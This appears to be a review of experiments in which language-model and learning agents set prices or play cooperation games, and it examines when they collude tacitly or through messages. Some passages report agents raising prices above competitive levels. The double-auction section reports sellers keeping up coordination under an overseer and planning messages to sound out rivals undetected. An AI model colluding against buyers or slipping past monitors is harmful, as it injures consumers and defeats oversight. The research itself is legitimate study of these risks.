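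Firms use language models to improve the instructions they give to other models. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, tested this in a market with two sellers. After each round of simulated markets, a separate model read the records and rewrote the strategic advice given to both agents. Total profit did not change significantly, but prices became steadier and the agents divided the profit more evenly. By the third round, each agent's profit was closer to its share of the monopoly profit than at the start, and this change carried over to new markets. The revised advice included keeping a stable discount relative to the rival and avoiding equal prices.

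Tian's agents both received the same advice, so they started with a common plan, which Harrington's firms lack. Independent firms would not normally share such advice, though they might if they bought it from the same supplier. A shared plan might make the agents less dependent on clear price signals, but the experiment doesn't test this because they saw each other's prices without error.

### When one agent sees less

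In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues change what agents can see. They begin with a model in which two sellers use grim trigger and may miss each other's price cuts, one more often than the other. As in the earlier calculation with missed defections, a seller needs more patience when its rival is less likely to notice cheating. If the rival notices an undercut with probability ρ, the lowest δ that sustains collusion in the prisoner's dilemma used there is 1/(1 + ρ), or 2/3 if the rival notices half of all undercuts.

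The seller with better data is therefore the one tempted to cheat, because its poorly informed rival may not catch it. Collusion needs both sellers to resist, so it depends on how often the seller with worse data detects undercutting. If one seller detects every undercut and the other only half, they must be as patient to sustain collusion as two sellers that each detect half. The model therefore gives no reason to think that unequal data are worse for collusion than equally poor data. It assumes that there are no false alarms and that both sellers learn of any undercut either one detects. Both assumptions make poor data less damaging to collusion.

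Keppo and colleagues had two agents based on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 set prices for up to 1,000 rounds. The competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price $1.92. Each agent could look back over 100 rounds of its own prices, sales and profits and, in the main version, its rival's prices. It did not know the demand function. When both agents could see each other's prices and were told to value future profits highly, they settled at an average of $1.80, 22 per cent above the competitive price. When one agent could not see its rival's prices, the average fell to $1.58, 7 per cent above the competitive price. The researchers ran each version ten times, and prices varied little from run to run.

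One run shows how this could happen. The agent that could not see its rival's prices chose $1.60 early on and stayed there. The other tried $1.65 in round 7, saw no response and later began testing $1.55, where it settled. Its stated reason was that a slightly lower price would win more customers. The missing data protected buyers in this run because the less informed agent could not follow a price increase and its rival learned that it could undercut safely.

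The result does not show what would happen if both agents lost the same data. Unable to observe each other, they might compete harder, or both might settle at a high price and stay there. The less informed agent also still had indirect information about its rival's price, because demand in this market had no random element. As long as it kept its own price unchanged, any fall in its sales had to come from a price cut by its rival, although the agent did not seem to use this information.

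In a shorter test with GPT-5-mini, a newer model, prices were 57 per cent above the competitive level when both agents saw everything and 42 per cent above it when one could not see its rival's prices. The fall was 15 percentage points for both models, but it removed about two thirds of the increase above the competitive level for DeepSeek and only about a quarter for GPT-5-mini. Even with one agent missing this information, the GPT-5-mini pair charged more than the fully informed DeepSeek pair. There were only five runs per version, but the test suggests that DeepSeek's drop to 7 per cent may depend as much on the model as on the data available to the agents.

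### More sellers and different kinds of agent

Keppo and colleagues also added sellers, all with full data. Prices rose further, to $2.00, with three sellers and fell to $1.63 with four. With five, the agents did not settle within 1,000 rounds.

The paper compares all of these prices with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price would be lower with more sellers. The last two columns below allow for this, using figures that are not in the paper but were recalculated from its demand function.

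| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 | Competitive price for this number | Above that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

On this basis, three sellers reached the full monopoly price for their market, and five still charged 15 per cent above the competitive price. The 15 per cent figure is based on the lowest price any of the five charged in the last round. The five sellers may have been colluding weakly or still searching for a good price. Either way, adding sellers seems to protect buyers less than the published percentages suggest.

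When Keppo and colleagues paired a language-model agent with a Q-learning program, prices were 2 per cent above the competitive level if the program had stopped learning and 8 per cent above it if the program kept learning. Neither pairing converged, but the test lasted 1,000 rounds, which is too short to show whether a mixed pair would eventually learn to collude. The program had trained against a copy of itself, and Calzolari and colleagues found that even two Q-learning programs need thousands of periods to adjust to a new partner.

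Some field evidence suggests that mixed markets are less prone to collusion. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and co-authors, which found that margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted pricing algorithms. But mixing model sizes made little difference to the price that agents reached. A 32-billion-parameter agent and a 14-billion-parameter agent reached nearly the same price as two large agents, with the larger agent leading and the smaller one following, although the mixed pair took more than twice as long.

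### Would worse data protect buyers?

Regulators have started to restrict the data pricing software can use. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and the US Department of Justice sued it in 2024 for using landlords' private data to align rents. Under a settlement the Department announced in November 2025, the software may not use competitors' non-public data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only if they are at least a year old. The Department published the proposed final judgment in 2026, and such a judgment needs a court's approval.

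Keppo and colleagues see their experiment as support for this approach. It supports the general idea that hiding data can lower prices, but it only loosely resembles the settlement. They hid ordinary prices from one seller, while the settlement removes private data from every landlord that uses the software, and landlords can still look up advertised rents. The simulations by Calzolari and colleagues are closer to a restriction that affects everyone equally, and in them collusion became less profitable but survived. The simulations by Dou and colleagues suggest that removing past prices completely can end collusion that depends on punishment, at least where prices had been informative.

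None of these experiments tests delayed prices, or prices with random errors added on purpose. The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives a rough idea of what a delay could do. Suppose a seller can undercut for k rounds before its rival finds out, and grim trigger follows. Cheating then earns 5 for k rounds and 1 afterwards, so the seller will cooperate only if

3 ≥ 5(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏ,

or δᵏ ≥ 1/2. With monthly rounds and a delay of one year, δ must be at least 0.94 a month. This rules out impatient sellers, but a firm that discounts profits by 10 per cent a year has a monthly δ of about 0.99 and could still collude. A Q-learning program that remembers only last month's prices could not, because it would no longer be able to connect the punishment with the offence. A delay might therefore work against simple programs and fail against agents that keep long records.

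Random errors could protect buyers by hiding price cuts from rivals, so that the cuts go unpunished, and by setting off price wars when programs mistake noise for a price cut. But restricting the data that programs see can backfire if the remaining data is still informative. With constant demand, Q-learning programs colluded more successfully when they saw only the market price than when they saw each other's output. Noise may also replace punishment with over-pruning, in which programs abandon competitive strategies after unlucky results. Restricting data about rivals would not prevent this, because the programs aren't watching their rivals. It is less clear whether over-pruning raises prices in ordinary product markets, since Calzolari and colleagues' programs continued to respond to low prices even with large demand shocks.

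Keppo and colleagues note that rental records show both what tenants are willing to pay and what rival landlords charge. They also note that limiting firms' data about customers can sometimes leave customers worse off.

In the GPT-5-mini test, changing the instructions had a much larger effect than hiding data. When Keppo and colleagues told two fully informed agents to avoid collusion, prices fell from 57 per cent above the competitive level to 29 per cent below it, close to cost. They point out that firms may have little reason to give such an instruction, and that an authority might not be able to check whether firms had given it.

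## Language-model agents that exchange messages

The pricing agents in the last section could influence one another only through prices. Language-model agents can also send each other messages, and researchers have switched this channel on and off, narrowed it, filled it with meaningless numbers and corrupted it. Comparing the same agents with and without the channel shows how much explicit collusion adds to tacit collusion.

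### Switching the channel on

Han, Wu and Xiao (2023), in *"Guinea Pig Trials" Utilizing GPT*, had GPT-4 set prices for two firms with similar products. The competitive price was 6 and the cartel price 8. Prices settled at about 7 without messages and close to 8 with them. Under the study's demand function, each firm earns 3,200 per round at a price of 6, 3,500 at 7 and 3,600 at 8, so the agents captured about three quarters of the gain from collusion without messages. If garbling the messages had only brought prices back down to 7, the firms would have lost just the remaining quarter.

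That market used a formula to represent buyers. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) used language models for the buyers too, so buyers could refuse a high price. Five buyers and five sellers traded metal for 30 rounds, and each agent could trade one lot per round. A lot was worth $100 to a buyer and cost a seller $80. The GPT-4.1 sellers could send the other sellers a message each round in ten sessions, but could not communicate in ten others. Messages arrived in the following round. The instructions did not suggest using them to collude.

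With messages, sellers asked for higher and increasingly similar prices, and a second model scored their private reasoning as showing more intention to coordinate. The effect on what buyers paid is less clear, because the average price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap. The sellers' total profit was lower with messages, at $451 against $613, though these intervals also overlap. The averages imply roughly 43 trades with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. Sellers that could exchange messages seem to have held out for higher prices and sold less often, although they made more of their high asks towards the end.

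Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price. But with five sellers and five buyers, supply equals demand at any price between $80 and $100, and $90 is the price that splits the gain evenly between buyers and sellers. An average slightly above $90 could reflect hard bargaining as much as collusion.

In further sessions, the researchers warned sellers that an overseer was reading their messages. If the overseer found clear collusion, it limited every seller to five characters per message. Sellers kept sending arrows and emojis, but the average price fell to $86.24, and its interval lies below the one for unmonitored messages. Because the warning, the reprimand and the limit were applied together, it isn't clear how much the character limit contributed. When a chief executive also threatened to decommission sellers with poor margins, the overseer made almost no difference, and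 the price stayed at about $96. Sellers under the same pressure may hold out for the same price without having to agree on it.

### One word or one sentence

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2026) had four agents play a stag hunt with and without a channel that carried one word from each agent. The agents never cooperated without the channel, and their cooperation rate with it was 48.3 per cent. The preprint (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) had reported 96.7 per cent.

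The published abstract does not explain why the figure fell from 96.7 to 48.3 per cent. The total may have doubled while the number of successes stayed the same, since 29 out of 30 rounds to 96.7 per cent and 29 out of 60 to 48.3 per cent, but this is only a guess. El Mir and colleagues' ordinary baseline, with the same four model families, reached 77 per cent. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but all these figures are far above zero.

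A single word may have been enough because the agents had little reason to lie. With the payoffs El Mir and colleagues used, an agent that hunts a hare gains nothing by persuading the others to hunt the stag.

Madmoun and Lahlou's preprint also covers a public goods game, in which four agents contribute to a common pot and can pay to punish one another. The experimenters multiply the pot, then share it out. With a multiplier of 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent but lowered the average payoff from 184 to 128, as agents that announced cooperative intentions became targets for exploitation and punishment. With a multiplier of 4, messages raised contributions from 55 to 100 per cent and the average payoff from 458 to 480. But if the four agents share the pot equally, a multiplier of 4 returns a full token to the contributor for every token paid in, so messages worked best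 when agents had nothing to gain by holding back.

Lore and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, tested whether messages make play steadier. Four small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas and could exchange one sentence before each choice. Lore and Heydari averaged each round's cooperation rate over 100 games, fitted a smooth curve to the ten averages, and measured how far the averages lay from it. Messages reduced this distance in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and social setting, and 17 of these reductions were statistically significant. In the business setting, the distance for Qwen 2.5 fell from 41 percentage points to less than half a point.

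Random choices can't explain swings of 41 points, because over 100 separate games they would move the average by only about 5. Agents in different games must have been changing their choices in the same rounds, perhaps by alternating between cooperation and defection. The swings also persisted when Lore and Heydari set the models to give their most likely answer every time. Messages seem to have stopped the agents from switching in the same rounds, rather than reducing random noise.

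Steadier play can also occur without cooperation, since agents that defect in every round are perfectly steady. Steadiness could help sellers that punish defections, because a rival that often changes course can look like it is cheating. But Han and colleagues found that prices settled more smoothly without messages, because agents that could send them kept trying small price changes.

Lore and Heydari then placed 50 agents in a network, where each agent sent one message to all its neighbours. Full sentences made play steadier or had no clear effect. When the agents could send only one word, play became significantly less steady than with no messages in three of the twelve combinations of model and network, and steadier in two. The changes were small, at one or two percentage points. Lore and Heydari suggest that a single word without context adds noise, so sending no messages may be better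 than sending very short ones. When agents played in pairs, however, the one-word limit made little difference. Agents may cope with short messages when each message has one reader and refers to one decision.

### Messages without meaning

In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) varied whether the messages that agents saw meant anything. Pairs of GPT-4o agents played four games. Depending on the condition, they could write plain English, exchange numbers of their own choosing, see random numbers inserted by the experimenters, which resemble babbling, or receive nothing. The prompt also made each agent either cooperative or selfish.

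In single-round games, the agents' personalities usually mattered more than the channel. No kind of message had a noticeable effect in the snowdrift game, in which each player does best by defecting if the other cooperates and by cooperating if the other defects. Messages also changed little in a game where cooperating is always the best choice.

In the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, messages in plain English and messages made of decimal numbers the agents had chosen themselves both lowered cooperation when a cooperative agent met a selfish one. When two selfish agents played the prisoner's dilemma, plain English messages raised cooperation, but numeric messages did not.

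Over ten rounds, two cooperative agents always ended up cooperating fully, even when the channel carried random numbers. For mixed pairs, plain English had the opposite effect from the one it had in a single round, and it produced the most cooperation in both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. Numbers generally produced less cooperation, and it mattered little whether they were random or chosen by the agents. An exception was the repeated snowdrift game, where pairs that saw random numbers cooperated more than pairs with no messages. There is no obvious reason for this, and each combination of personalities and messages had only 20 games.

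Buscemi and colleagues also compared how cooperation rose and fell over the ten rounds. The correlation with the plain-English games was 0.49 when agents communicated in decimal numbers, 0.44 when they received nothing, and 0.30 to 0.35 when the numbers were random. The first two figures are too close to suggest that decimal numbers worked as a substitute for conversation.

The results for repeated games mostly describe the tenth round, which the agents knew was the last, so they had no strategic reason to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Earlier rounds would be a better guide to tacit collusion.

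### When reports are corrupted

None of these experiments varied how often a message was wrong. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested seven models on a stag hunt, each in groups of up to five copies of the same model. In the main setting, each agent that hunted the stag earned 4 if at least three of the five did so, and nothing otherwise. An agent that hunted hare always earned 2. The agents chose in turn and could read the choices and explanations of those before them.

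Liu and colleagues picked some agents at random and reversed every choice they made. If one of these agents chose the stag, the game counted its choice as the hare, and the other agents read that it had chosen the hare, along with a new explanation to match. No agent knew about the reversals.

The hunt succeeded 97 per cent of the time with one corrupted agent and 12 per cent of the time with four. Most of this fall came directly from the experimenters reversing agents' choices. If all five agents choose the stag and the experimenters reverse three of those choices, only two stag hunters remain and the hunt fails. Based on the agents' original choices, 78 per cent of hunts would still have succeeded with four corrupted agents. The false reports therefore seem to have discouraged agents only moderately. But the games lasted at most four rounds, which left little time for distrust to build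 up, and there was no five-player group without corruption for comparison.

The altered reports came true, so an agent that read "hare" and expected a hare was right. This makes the design less like message error and more like the experiments in which a computer sometimes carries out the opposite of what a player intended. A garbled sales report, by contrast, makes a seller look like a cheat even though it kept to the plan.

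A direct test would alter a known share of messages without altering the agents' actions. Agents would also need to set prices repeatedly, because a stag hunt gives them no reason to cheat. Of the researchers discussed here, only Liu and colleagues varied the amount of corruption. El Mir and colleagues hid messages from some agents, but none of these researchers varied the share of messages lost at random or the length of delays. Other experiments may have done so.

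### Codes that learning agents invent

Language models already share a language, but simpler learning programs have to invent one. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2024) tested whether two such programs can do this when their interests partly conflict. The sender saw one of six states and sent one of six initially meaningless messages, and the receiver then chose an action. As in Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender wanted the action to be higher than the receiver did, by an amount b. Both programs learned from past payoffs, much as the Q-learning programs did.

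Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 values of b, and nearly all of them ended at or close to a Nash equilibrium. The programs shared less information as b rose. When b was between 0.1 and 0.3, they reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one. Above 0.3, where babbling is the only equilibrium, they largely stopped communicating. Learning usually took several hundred thousand rounds. Adding three extra messages slowed learning but didn't change the result. Limiting the programs to three messages in total could prevent them from reaching the more informative equilibria.

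In one variation, where low states were more likely than high ones, the receiver did worse than if it had ignored the messages, and the sender did better. A seller's program could in principle learn to mislead a rival's program in this way.

In Condorelli and Furlan's simulations, every message arrived intact, so the results cannot show whether learning programs would find the more informative equilibria that a few message errors allow in *Noisy Talk*. The programs also had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not use messages to coordinate punishments.

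Programs that train together often develop a code that other programs don't understand. Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Channel Randomisation Methods for Zero-Shot Communication*, introduced errors during training to prevent this. In their game, a teacher and a student see three items one after another, and the teacher sends a symbol with each. Then only the teacher sees one of the items again and sends a symbol, and the student has to identify the item. Programs trained in the ordinary way were always right with their training partner, but only 39 per cent of the time with an unfamiliar partner, close to the one third expected from random guessing.

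Cope and Schoots then changed some of the teacher's symbols at random during training and rewarded both programs for following whatever code resulted. The programs had to set up a new code in each game instead of relying on a fixed one. When 30 per cent of symbols changed, accuracy with strangers rose to 98 per cent. The new rewards did not help when no symbols changed. When every symbol changed, accuracy was only 49 per cent, because the teacher never learned to build a code itself. Accuracy was 96 per cent when all the symbols were scrambled the same way throughout a game.

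Errors in training could therefore help sellers' programs communicate even if they have never met. But the strangers communicated over a channel without errors and had identical interests. The teacher also had to keep track of each change, whereas the sender of a garbled message gets no sign that anything went wrong.

### Copies of the same model

Sellers that use the same language model may coordinate without exchanging messages. Suppose that, given a certain prompt, a model chooses A nine times out of ten and B otherwise. Two copies that choose independently will match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of the time. If both always give their most likely answer and receive exactly the same text, they will match every time. Errors in messages can't disturb this kind of coordination, because it comes from the copies' shared training.

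The same similarity is a disadvantage when sellers want to divide a market. Two identical copies with identical prompts would both choose the north, for example, while two sellers choosing at random would pick different regions half the time. The copies need some difference, such as their firms' names, and a common rule for using it. They might well think of the same rule, such as giving the north to the firm that comes first in the alphabet. Once trading begins, they also see different sales figures, which can lead them to different conclusions about whether a rival has cheated.

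There is some evidence that similar models coordinate more easily. In Madmoun and Lahlou's preprint, groups made up of two same-family pairs cooperated 52 per cent of the time without messages, while groups of models from four different families never did. But the groups also differed in which models took part, and one cautious agent can make cooperation fail in a stag hunt, so similarity may not explain the difference.

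The double auction gives less support. Agrawal and colleagues found an average price of $91.44 when all sellers used GPT-4.1, $88.63 when all used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and $89.37 when the two models were mixed. The intervals overlap, and the mixed group had the highest average profit. These sellers could exchange messages, so the comparison does not isolate what copies of the same model can do without communicating.

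In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, two patient copies of GPT-5-mini raised prices, but two short-sighted copies charged 29 per cent less than the competitive price, so even copies of the same model follow the incentives in their instructions. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a market in which four different language models set prices and cannot communicate. If prices rise in such a market, it cannot be because the sellers share a model, though different models may have learned similar habits from similar text.

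### Older models and small games

Much of this evidence involves GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Mixtral, which are no longer the latest models. Lore and Heydari chose small models deliberately, partly because trading systems may need programs that run quickly. Liu and colleagues used newer models, including a December 2025 version of GPT-5.2.

Newer models may be less inclined to cooperate without a reason. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models in four social dilemmas, and all six consistently defected in single-round games. The paper cites earlier work in which older models were more forgiving than people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Experiments with older models may therefore exaggerate how well agents tolerate false alarms.

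Newer models won't necessarily collude less. Tewolde and colleagues found that the models mostly justified their choices by self-interest and strategic reasoning, which can also favour cooperation in a repeated game. Repetition did lead the models to cooperate, but they cooperated much less when their co-players varied. Sellers in a market with few entrants keep the same rivals, which makes cooperation easier.

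Cooperation in a small game is only a rough substitute for collusion. Collusion harms buyers, who can respond by buying less, whereas success in a stag hunt harms no one outside the group. Agents in these games are also told every payoff, while sellers usually have to learn how customers react to a price. An agent that readily cooperates in a game might avoid fixing prices because it recognises that doing so is illegal. In the overseen double auction, one seller planned a message that would sound out the others without signalling collusion.

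Tewolde and colleagues found that binding contracts and mediators led to the most cooperation. A mediator acts for every player that delegates its decision to it, and chooses their actions based on which players have delegated. A pricing service used by several competing sellers could play a similar role. The sellers would not need to message each other, so unreliable messages between them would not protect buyers.
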